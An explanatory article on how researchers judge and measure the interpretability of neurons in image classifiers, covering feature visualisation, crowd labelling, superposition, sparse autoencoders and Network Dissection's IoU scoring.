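# Judging neurons by eye: why the interpretability of feature visualisations has been hard to measure

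## What is judged when someone looks at a neuron's images

A neural network that classifies photographs consists of layers of simple computing units, called neurons by analogy with the brain. Nobody decides in advance what each neuron will respond to. Training adjusts the connections between neurons until most of the network's answers are right, and researchers have to work out afterwards what a given neuron responds to. This work is called interpretability research, and for image networks the most common method is to judge by eye. A researcher gathers the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly, decides what they have in common, and records a label such as "curve detector", "dog head" or "unclear".

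The person looking at a neuron's images usually decides whether the neuron is interpretable. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, count this "inherent subjectivity" as one of two major problems in studying neurons one at a time. Researchers have tried to turn the judgement into a measurement by using crowds of labellers, annotated datasets, controlled experiments and, lately, other models as judges. Each attempt replaces only some parts of what a lone observer does, so it helps to know what those parts are.

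Physiologists judged neurons by images before researchers applied the method to artificial networks. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from single cells in its primary visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a certain position and angle. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes how the same technique led later researchers along the visual pathway to cells that preferred faces and, eventually, the actress Halle Berry. Physiologists named such cells by their preferred stimuli, the images that made them fire most. Such a name can be no better than the set of images the experimenter thought to show, and the same weakness affects the method when it is used on artificial networks.

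### Units and activations

Given an image, each neuron outputs a number called its activation, which is high when the neuron responds strongly. Much of the work on this subject concerns convolutional networks, in which a layer slides small filters across the image and records how well each position matches. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, and a layer typically has hundreds of channels. The neurons in a channel all respond to the same pattern in different places, so researchers usually try to explain the channel as a whole. In the literature, "unit" can mean either one neuron or one channel, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) note in *Don't trust your eyes*.

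A channel yields a grid of values for each image, but ranking images requires one number per image. Klindt and colleagues average over all positions, which is reasonable but favours textures over small parts before anyone looks at the images. In a 14 × 14 grid, a dog's eye that drives one position to 20 and leaves the other 195 at zero gives an average of about 0.1. A rug that drives every position to 2 gives an average of 2, so it ranks far above the eye, even though the eye produced the stronger response at its own position. Taking the maximum instead would reverse the order.

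### Found pictures and made pictures

People inspect two kinds of picture. The first is top-activating images, which are natural photographs. A researcher runs a dataset through the network, sorts the images by how strongly they activate the unit, and keeps the top few, usually nine. The dataset is very often ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 for validation. Nine images are about one in 5,500 of the validation set.

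Photographs are the kind of input the network processes, but each one contains many things. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a bird on a branch. If it excites a unit, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch, and the photograph alone does not show which. The researchers add that the most revealing image may not be in the dataset, and that the top nine images may all be of one type even if the unit responds to several.

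A feature visualisation is a synthetic image, which a researcher produces by optimisation so that it strongly activates the chosen unit. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the idea in 2009 under the name activation maximisation. Write a(x) for the unit's activation on an image x. The aim is to find the image

x* = arg maxₓ [ a(x) − R(x) ]

where R(x) is a regularisation penalty, a number that grows as the image departs from what the researcher considers a natural picture. The usual way to search is gradient ascent. Starting from random noise, the algorithm works out for every pixel which small change would raise the activation and which would lower the penalty, changes all the pixels slightly, and repeats:

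xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ − ε₂ ∂R(xₜ)/∂xₜ

The two constants ε₁ and ε₂ set how far each step goes. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout; only the image changes.

Without the penalty, the search tends to end in high-frequency noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that they optimised for the output neuron "bell pepper" with no penalty. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but no person would recognise one in it. Researchers therefore add preferences to the search. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the search favours smooth images. Smooth surfaces in the finished image are then no evidence that the unit responds strongly to smooth surfaces. Other methods blur the image a little at each step, or shift and rotate it at random so that only robust patterns survive. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017),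 in *Feature Visualization*, the article that popularised the technique, point out that penalties on high frequencies suppress genuine edges along with the noise. The most photographic results come from searching among the outputs of a second network trained to generate realistic images. The article concedes that it may then be unclear what came from the unit and what came from the generator.

*"I know it when I see it"* (Offert, 2017) describes regularisation as a "pre-interpretation", an act of making sense that takes place before the viewer's own. *Feature Visualization*, an essay by the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems, adds that researchers kept a change to the procedure when it made the pictures more intelligible to them. The pictures may still suggest what a unit does, but their intelligibility is poor evidence that units are intelligible, because researchers selected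 the methods to produce intelligible pictures. Even with this selection, current methods often produce unrecognisable images full of repeated patterns and artefacts, according to *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025).

Synthetic images, in return, make it easier to tell what causes a neuron to fire. A photograph of a bird may also show a branch, even if the neuron responds only to the bird. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that everything in an optimised image is there because it made the neuron fire more. This is strictly true only when R is zero, and the image is then usually noise. But a smoothness penalty cannot produce a snout by itself, so the argument remains fairly strong for the weaker penalties.

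### Seven dog faces and two rugs

Suppose the nine images that most activate a unit in a middle layer are seven close-ups of dog faces and two photographs of shaggy rugs. Two careful observers, Ruth and Karl, have to say what the unit detects from these images. Doing so requires them to answer several questions, and they may disagree on every one.

Ruth and Karl must first decide whether the nine images show a pattern. Ruth thinks they do, because seven of the nine show dogs. This is unlikely to be luck. If a tenth of the dataset shows dogs, nine images drawn at random would include seven or more dogs about three times in a million. Karl accepts the calculation but still hesitates, because he thinks a pattern should cover all nine. He might also object that random images are the wrong comparison, because a network that has learned to tell over a hundred breeds of dog apart will have many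 units that favour dogs, and if half the units in the layer show mostly dogs, seven dogs are weak evidence about this one. Ruth and Karl can't tell from the images alone how many exceptions a pattern may have or what it should be compared with.

Even if they agree that the images have something in common, they still have to name it. Ruth writes "dog face" and treats the rugs as errors by the unit. Karl writes "fur", which makes all nine images correct. Ruth can ask why there are no bears or sheep. Karl can answer that the dataset contains so many dogs that even a pure fur detector would show mostly dogs. He can also ask why the exceptions are rugs rather than foxes and wolves, which he would expect a dog-face detector to confuse with dogs. Labels at other levels of generality also fit, such as "animal" or "brown shaggy surface".

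*Feature Visualization* describes a similar real case, unit 143 in the mixed4a layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. A single optimised picture had two eyes and only downward-curving edges, and looked like the top of a dog's head. The paper then generated several pictures at once, with an extra term in the objective that pushed them to differ from one another. Some of these had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, which showed that the first picture had supported the wrong reading. The paper concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture, and found support for this among the dataset images, where a spoon of about the right colour and texture had also excited the unit.

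Whether an observer thinks the unit detects one thing or several depends partly on the name they give it. Karl sees one thing, fur, and counts the rugs as ordinary examples of it. If Ruth starts to take the rugs into account, she will see two things, dog faces and rugs. Both have read the pictures correctly, but they differ over how much two images must share to count as the same thing. Researchers also dispute what counts as one feature. If the last two photographs had been of car bonnets, Karl would have had no word to cover all nine, and both observers would probably have said that the unit detects several things.

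A label that fits a unit's strongest responses may not fit its weaker ones. The nine images come from the extreme end of the unit's responses, and most images that excite it do so less strongly. Karl scrolls down to photographs at half the maximum activation and finds doormats, dry grass and a tweed jacket, so even "fur" is too narrow, and "dog face" describes only the peak. Ruth replies that the peak is what needs a name, because the strong responses matter most to the layers above. They have different ideas of what the label is for, and both are defensible. Olah and colleagues report that for the curve detectors in GoogLeNet, images with moderate activations generally show less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly wrong angle, so the label gradually fits less well. Other units can't be assumed to behave this way. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve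 Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that people predict a unit's responses far less well when the test images come from less extreme parts of its range.

You can't tell from a one-word label on a neuron how these decisions were made. Two researchers can both write "dog" when one means that most of the top nine images show dogs and the other means that dogs and only dogs activate the neuron, whether weakly or strongly.

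### More features than units

A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. The standard example of a polysemantic unit is unit 55 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues insist that these have no subtle property in common, since the optimised pictures show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. They contrast this unit with one that fires for dog heads facing either left or right, which they count as responding to a single feature in two poses. An observer has to judge whether the features are unrelated. This judgement also affects how the connections between units can be interpreted. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single connection between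 them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can interpret it in isolation.

The leading explanation of why polysemantic units exist is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by using overlapping directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the layer's units, and a single unit is the case where only one weight is nonzero. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were present most of the time, but stored more of them, along overlapping directions, when they were rare. Five directions spread evenly around a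 circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. This interference does little harm if two features seldom occur together, and the network's non-linear step can filter out small amounts of it. Olah and colleagues saw something similar in GoogLeNet, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal over units that mainly detect dogs. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large networks, and *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, an online essay, warns against using "superposition" and "polysemanticity" interchangeably. A layer with exactly as many features as units could still have only polysemantic units, if the features lay along directions that weren't aligned with single units.

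If features lie along directions that no single unit picks out, researchers need a way to find those directions, and most now use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector e into a longer list of numbers, z = σ(W(e − b) + c), where W, b and c are learned and σ is a function that leaves most entries at zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original as ê = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b, where each d is one direction in the dictionary. Training rewards a close match between ê and e. Early versions kept z sparse with a penalty on its size, which also suppressed the weaker features. The Top-k version, as *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) describes it, keeps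 the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. In a typical recent example, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the 768 dimensions of a vision model's layer with 7,680 learned directions and allowed 38 of them to be active at a time. Researchers hope that each direction is monosemantic. Chiaburu and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, and stress that however sparse a dictionary is, its entries may not match any human concept. To find out whether they do, somebody has to collect the top-activating images for each direction and look at them. This is the same task Ruth and Karl had before, and in the example above it involves ten times as many things to name.

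### Agreement and correctness

If a judge labels a unit "dog face", another judge might not reach the same verdict, or the verdict might be false of the unit. Psychologists who build tests call the first a problem of reliability and the second a problem of validity. A procedure is reliable if independent judges, or the same judge a month later, reach the same verdict. Researchers usually report this as inter-rater agreement, preferably corrected for chance. For the procedure to be valid, the verdicts must be right about what it claims to measure, which here is what makes the unit respond.

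Judges can agree and still be wrong. If most of a unit's nine images show a dog, a hundred people asked to name the most common object will all write "dog". If the unit actually responds to fur, the procedure is perfectly reliable but gives the wrong answer every time. Recruiting more judges does not help, because they all see the same nine pictures and are misled in the same way.

Disagreement between judges does as much damage, even when one of them is right. Suppose Karl is right about the fur and Ruth is wrong. If the unit counts as explained when Karl judges it and unexplained when Ruth does, the score measures the judge as much as the unit, and nobody who has only the two verdicts can tell which to keep. Comparisons between networks also become unreliable, since a difference in scores may come from the raters. A measure of interpretability therefore needs to be reliable, so that its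 scores are repeatable, and valid, so that they are about the network.

In an experiment by Colin and colleagues, participants saw pictures for a direction, described it in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers measured agreement as the similarity between different people's descriptions, and plausibility as the similarity between a description and the image regions that activated the direction most. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, one of the six vision models in the study, with a score of 3.68, but it came last on agreement and second to last on plausibility. The lowest confidence score was 3.38, so the exact order of the models on confidence matters little, but the feeling of having understood was plainly a poor guide to agreement or plausibility. Plausibility also falls short of full validity, because it compares a description only with the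 nine images that activate the direction most, and a description that fits those may fail for all the images that activate it less.

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's pictures without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. Psychologists would call this a failure of validity rather than reliability, because every viewer might agree about a picture that has nothing to do with the unit's normal behaviour.

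Evidence that a label is valid must come from something other than the images that suggested it. Olah and colleagues did extensive work to get such evidence for curve detectors, a single family of units in one layer. They drew artificial curves of varying angle and curvature and checked that the units fired only near the expected orientation. They rotated photographs and saw that as one detector stopped firing, its neighbour started. They found that the incoming weights were arranged in the shape of a curve. Finally, they built curve detectors by setting weights by hand, and these behaved much like the originals. They still acknowledged that they might have missed some rare second stimulus that made the units fire.

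## 2009 to 2017: labels given by authors, by crowds and by annotated datasets

In early work on deep image networks, the inventors of a method for picturing units usually also decided what the pictures showed. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, calls this a major limitation because the interpretation is subjective and typically rests on visual inspection. Readers also had to trust the authors' choice of units, because a page has room for only a few dozen from each layer, and showing only the clearest ones gives a misleading idea of the rest. By 2017 researchers had tried paying crowd workers to name the units, and then naming them with a dataset of labelled pixels.

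### Units named by their authors

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, applied activation maximisation to networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural photographs. For each of three layers, they printed pictures for 36 units in the digit networks and 144 in the photograph networks, but did not say how they chose the units. They judged the third-layer pictures "interpretable and quite complex" and thought some resembled digits. They also compared activation maximisation with two other ways of picturing a unit. They admitted they had no objective measure for this, and preferred activation maximisation because its results looked more interesting.

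They did make two checks that relied less on visual judgement. They ran the search from nine random starting images per unit, and it reached similar activations each time. They also fed each unit's optimised picture to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for. Both results support the claim that the picture belongs to the unit, but they had no test for whether a person looking at the picture would give it the right name.

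Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, chose the concept before the neuron. They trained a network with a billion connections on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then searched it for a face detector. Their test set held 13,026 faces and about 24,000 other images. For every neuron, they tried 20 activation thresholds and recorded the best accuracy with which it separated faces from the rest. The best neuron reached 81.7%, while answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%. A similar search on cat faces found what became known as the "cat neuron", with an accuracy of about 75% against the same 64.8% baseline. The researchers then looked at the images that excited these neurons most, and at optimised images, to confirm that the neurons responded to faces and cats.

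These accuracies don't depend on what anyone saw in the pictures. Picking the best of many neurons on the same images used to score them inflates the result a little, but with 37,000 images chance moves an accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. The researchers also gave simple filters a similar advantage by taking the best of 100,000, which reached 74% on faces. But the name "cat neuron" suggests a more accurate detector than the score supports. The neuron beats the constant answer by ten points, avoiding little more than a quarter of that answer's errors, so it must still miss many cats or fire for many other things. The top images also came only from a test set that was about 35% cats. And finding one neuron by searching for a match to "cat" doesn't show how many other neurons in the network a person could name.

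*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) has the fairest choice of units in this period. It shows a random subset of the channels in layers 2 to 5 of a network trained on ImageNet. For each channel, it prints the photograph patches that produced the nine strongest activations, with a projection beside each patch. To make a projection, Zeiler and Fergus kept the chosen activation, set all others in the layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels, which showed the parts of the patch that had caused the activation. For one channel in layer 5, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel responded to the grass in the background and ignored the objects in front.

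As a check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three test images, and the activity of the strongest channel dropped when the square covered the structure shown in the projection. But they chose the label "grass" themselves, as well as "dog faces" and "bird's legs" for other channels, and a figure of examples doesn't show how many channels had no clear theme.

### Random directions look coherent too

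Karl suspected that random images were the wrong comparison for the unit with the dog faces and rugs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues instead compared units with random directions in the same layer.

Write φ(x) for the list of activations that a layer produces for an image x. To find the top image for unit i, one searches a set of held-out images for the x that maximises

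⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

where eᵢ is a list with a one in place i and zeros everywhere else. The product is then simply the activation of unit i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a list v of random numbers and maximised

⟨φ(x), v⟩ = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x)

which is a mixture of all the units in arbitrary proportions. They did this for a network trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and for AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier. Among the digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The researchers found the two kinds of row equally meaningful. They concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer contains, and that the information lies in the whole space of activations and not in single units.

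This could happen because images of the same kind tend to produce similar activations, so they lie close together in the layer's activation space. For any direction in that space, some group of similar images will lie farthest along it, and most of the top ten will come from that group. With only ten kinds of digit, a random direction will often produce a row of the same digit, such as twos.

If random directions yield coherent top images as often as units do, coherence can't show that a unit has a special role in the network. A researcher who finds a theme in the top images of 80 out of 100 units would still need a comparison with 100 random directions, inspected in the same way, to learn what distinguishes units.

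The unit's label can still be true, however random directions behave. If a unit's strongest images all contain a loop, images with loops do excite it strongly. Units and random directions may also still differ, because two directions can look equally coherent at the top of their range and differ everywhere else. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain the rest of the range.

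Their evidence was also thin. They captioned and compared the rows themselves, without independent raters or a count of coherent and incoherent rows, so they relied on the same kind of inspection they were questioning. Even so, if a viewer can so easily find a theme in the images for a random direction, a theme in a unit's images needs further support before it can justify naming the unit.

### Sixty pictures and a crowd

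In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name neurons rather than doing it themselves. They studied two networks with AlexNet's design. One had learned to recognise the objects in ImageNet, and the other had learned to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets, from the 2.4 million photographs in the Places dataset. They wanted to know whether the scene network contained object detectors, even though it was trained without object labels.

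Before showing the photographs to workers, the researchers cropped each one to the part that had activated the unit. They covered a square of 11 × 11 pixels, recorded how much the activation changed, and repeated this at about 5,000 positions in each image. They then estimated the area the unit used from the positions where the activation changed most. In the last convolutional stage of the scene network, this area was about 72 pixels across, although the network's design allowed 195. Cropping makes a photograph of a bird on a branch less ambiguous, since a worker who sees only the branch will not name the bird.

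Workers saw the 60 regions that most strongly activated a unit. They described the common theme in their own words, for example "car", "blue" or "vertical lines", and marked the pictures that didn't fit it. They also put the theme into one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. The researchers included three pictures with strongly negative scores for the unit, and workers couldn't submit the task without marking those as misfits.

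A unit's precision was the percentage of its pictures that the worker accepted as fitting the theme. The researchers set a cut-off of 75%, or 45 of 60 pictures, and around 60% of the units in each layer passed it. They used only these units to plot how the six kinds of theme were distributed over the layers. Early layers had more units for simple elements and colours, and later layers had more for objects and scenes. In pool5, the last convolutional stage, 141 of the scene network's 256 units detected objects, including 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs in the same stage, and several more for parts of dogs.

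The researchers also tested the labels without relying on the 60 pictures. They used a separate set of annotated scenes to find which objects were most useful for telling the scene categories apart. The number of units that workers had labelled with an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most useful one, but only at 0.54 with how often it appeared in the scenes. The higher correlation would be hard to explain if the workers had been inventing themes.

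*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a later study of the same network design trained on the same scenes, gives exact counts by layer and category. It used a different rule. Three raters described each unit in a short phrase. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one if the raters disagreed, and then asked raters whether it was valid. The table counts the units whose phrase passed this check.

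| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a valid human label | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

The share of units with a valid label is lowest in conv2, at 49%, and highest in conv5, at 76%. Under this rule conv5 has 114 object units, compared with 141 in the earlier count for pool5, which is conv5 after a step that shrinks its grids. The two studies divided the categories differently, so both counts could be correct, but the number of object detectors found in a layer evidently depends on the counting method.

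A further problem with the 2014 measure of precision is that the same person chooses the label and marks the misfits. Suppose that 40 of a unit's 60 pictures show dogs and 20 show rugs. One worker writes "dog" and marks 20 misfits, so the unit has a precision of 67% and drops out. Another writes "fur" and marks none, so the same unit passes with 100%. The three planted pictures catch workers who aren't paying attention, but not workers who prefer broad labels.

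Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the general problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds to the dogs and the cat and to nothing else. Every image that excites it shows a pet, and every image that excites it also shows an animal, so both labels score 100% if one looks only at the exciting images. The label "animal" is too broad, but this becomes visible only when one looks at the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which leave the unit cold. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this score recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit fires. Zhou and colleagues treated the unit as a detector of the theme, and from that side the same percentage is precision.)

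Another possible score is the share of the label's images that excite the unit. "Animal" then falls to 50%, but "dog" scores 100% although it leaves out the cat. Intersection over union (IoU) penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow. It divides the number of images that have the label and excite the unit by the number that have the label, excite the unit, or both. The correct label, "pet", scores highest at 3/3 = 1, followed by "dog" at 2/3, "animal" at 3/6 and "cat" at 1/3.

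### Network Dissection

Computing an IoU requires knowing where a concept appears in images that don't excite the unit, which can't be learned from the unit's top 60 images. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used images in which people had already labelled nearly everything. For each concept in a long list, the method tests how well a unit's strong responses outline that concept in the images.

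The Broden dataset combines five existing datasets and has 1,197 concepts in six categories: 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. (These add up to 1,376, so some concepts probably belong to more than one category.) Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and most of the others to single pixels. A program assigned the colours, using names that match human perception. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

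The researchers ran all the images through the network and recorded the grid of activations for each channel, or unit. For each unit k they set a threshold Tₖ that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, across all positions in all images. In AlexNet's conv5 a grid has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, so with about 60,000 images the top 0.5% is about 50,000 positions. This sample is far broader than nine photographs, but it leaves out 99.5% of the unit's activations.

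Because the grid is much coarser than the image, they enlarged it to the size of the image by interpolating between positions. The pixels where the enlarged grid reaches the threshold form the unit's mask, Mₖ(x). They compared the mask with L_c(x), the pixels labelled with concept c, and computed

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over all images that have at least one label in the same category as c.

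A hypothetical dataset for the unit with the dog faces and rugs has three images of 100 pixels each. The rug photograph counts because it has the object label "rug".

| Image | Pixels in the unit's mask | Pixels labelled "dog" | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, close up | 20 | 50 | 15 | 55 |
| Dog in a garden | 10 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Rug | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

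In the first row, 20 + 50 counts the 15 shared pixels twice, so the union is 20 + 50 − 15 = 55. The IoU for "dog" is 20/100 = 0.20. The rug lowers the score by adding ten pixels to the union and none to the intersection, but most of the loss comes from the 60 dog pixels that the unit's mask left out. A worker who looked only at what the unit had marked would not have noticed those pixels.

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04, so the imaginary unit passes easily. If a unit passed for several concepts, they kept only the one with the highest score. They scored a whole layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so fifteen dog units add only one to the score.

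### Comparison with labels written by people

To test whether people would accept these labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images with the strongest regions highlighted and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They did this for the units in the table above that had a valid human label. Raters judged both the Network Dissection label and the human-written one, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues add that the raters weren't told which was which.

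| Labels that raters accepted | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| From Network Dissection | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues call the results comparable in the highest layer, which is generous for a gap of 20 points, and the gap varies widely between categories. In conv5 the raters accepted 86% of Network Dissection's labels for scene units, slightly more than the 81% for human labels. For texture units they accepted 39%, against 96% for human labels. There were only about 20 units of each kind, so the difference for scenes amounts to one unit, but the gap for textures is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers attribute the poor results in conv1 to the list of concepts, which had suitable colours and textures for only a minority of units.

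Some of the disagreements look like differences in description. For one conv4 unit, people wrote "windows" and Network Dissection assigned "chequered". For another, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the method assigned "crosswalk". Both labels in each pair could describe the same pictures, and the raters' votes don't show which label would better predict the unit's response to a new image.

The comparison also favours the human labels, because the researchers included a unit only if raters had already accepted its human label. This excluded 62 of the 256 units in conv5, so the comparison doesn't show whether Network Dissection found good labels where people had failed. The raters also saw only strongly activating regions, so a label that was much too broad would have passed, which was also a weakness of the crowd's precision measure in 2014.

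### Turning the axes

Bau and colleagues used their count of detectors to test Szegedy and colleagues' claim that units are no more meaningful than random directions. If the claim is right, replacing all the units in a layer with random directions should change which concepts have detectors, but leave the number of such concepts about the same. If training instead lines up concepts with single units, the number should fall.

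For example, suppose a layer has two units, one for lamps and one for dogs. Turning the axes by 45 degrees replaces them with two new directions, 0.71 × lamp + 0.71 × dog and 0.71 × dog − 0.71 × lamp. No information is lost, because the rotation can be reversed. But the sum responds to both lamps and dogs, so its mask fits neither concept well.

Bau and colleagues did the same with the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes. They multiplied the layer's output f(x) by a random 256-dimensional rotation Q, which turned each unit into a random mixture of all 256. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Smaller rotations in the same direction reduced the number by less. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors fell in both.

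The rotation does not make the network worse at its task. If the later layers compute g, replacing them with g(Qᵀr) undoes the rotation and gives exactly the same outputs. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also tested whether the later layers could learn to use the rotated activations directly. When they retrained those layers, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one. So a layer can lose most of its nameable units and remain just as useful for classification.

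This is strong evidence against the view that units in this layer are no different from random directions. Szegedy and colleagues may still have been right about their pictures. In the example with two units, suppose that lamps excite their unit somewhat more than dogs excite theirs. The nine images that most excite the sum may then all show lamps, and the sum will look like a perfect lamp detector. The dogs appear lower down, among the other strong activations, where they reduce the IoU. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found a real case. The top images for a rotated direction that best matched "head" looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. The 2013 and 2017 results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that the top few images are a poor way to tell units from random directions.

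The rotation test counts only matches with Broden's concepts, so a unit or direction that responds to something nameable outside that list counts as a failure. Random directions are also a weak baseline. The test shows that units match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do, but not whether carefully chosen mixtures would do better still. Researchers have since investigated this by having people evaluate units and learned directions.

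### The judgement that remains

Network Dissection labels units without an observer who studies each unit's pictures and thinks of a name. People chose the concepts, outlined the objects and set the thresholds beforehand, without knowing which units would benefit. Anyone who repeats the procedure on the same network gets the same labels. This allowed comparisons that would have been hopeless by eye. Bau and colleagues found, for example, that batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while accuracy stayed at about 50%. A network that had learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect from a sound measure, because it never received colour as input.

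Human judgement remains most obviously in the vocabulary. The researchers merged synonyms, dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 words that they considered too general, such as "machine" for a car. None of the six categories is for plain shapes, so the list has no natural place for the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied at length. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches an understandable concept that Broden lacks. They hoped to expand the list, but even a much longer one would contain only concepts that somebody had thought to label.

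The vocabulary can also influence comparisons between networks. Bau and colleagues found more unique detectors in networks trained on scenes than in those trained on ImageNet, and suggested that scenes encourage object detectors because each scene contains several objects. This may well be right, but as Karl noted, an ImageNet network may have many dog units, which all count as one detector if "dog" is the only label that fits. The count would then favour the scene network even if a person could name just as many units in the ImageNet network.

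Bau and colleagues report that cut-offs other than 0.04 change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. The number is therefore a poor measure of how many units are interpretable. The order does depend on what one counts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues ranked ResNet, a very deep network, above DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet by unique detectors, but VGG came first when they divided by the number of units in the layer. The choice between the two measures is a matter of preference, and they reasonably preferred the plain count because it better reflects the variety of concepts in a layer.

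Less obviously, the two thresholds together can exclude units that respond only to a common colour. A unit's mask covers about 0.5% of all positions, whatever the unit responds to. Suppose brown covers 20% of the pixels in Broden and a unit fires strongly only on brown. Its mask lies entirely inside the brown area, but its IoU is only 0.005/0.20 = 0.025, which is below the 0.04 threshold, so it doesn't count as a detector. Since every image has colour labels, no unit can count as a detector for a colour that covers more than an eighth of all pixels, however selective it is. This may have added to the method's difficulties in conv1, where most units with a valid human label respond to colours.

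For the same reason, equal scores can mean very different things. If dogs cover 10% of the pixels and a unit's mask covers 0.5%, all of it on dogs, its IoU is 0.05. If cups cover only 0.5% of the pixels, another unit with a mask of the same size can also score 0.05, even though about nine tenths of its mask lies on something else. Both units count as detectors, but someone who relied on the labels "dog" and "cup" to tell what caused each unit's strong responses would always be right about the first unit and usually wrong about the second.

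Matching a listed concept is thus different from being understandable. A unit can respond to something anyone would recognise and still fail because the list has no word for it, or it can pass with a label that would help nobody predict what it does. IoU is still one of the better ways to score a label. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by deleting half of the correct concept labels, or by adding wrong ones, and checking whether the score changed. IoU was one of only five that passed both tests, and the share of top images that fit the label was among those that failed. But they describe passing as necessary, not sufficient, for a reliable measure. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), which also used Network Dissection, acknowledges that the method relies on training to produce units that people can interpret.

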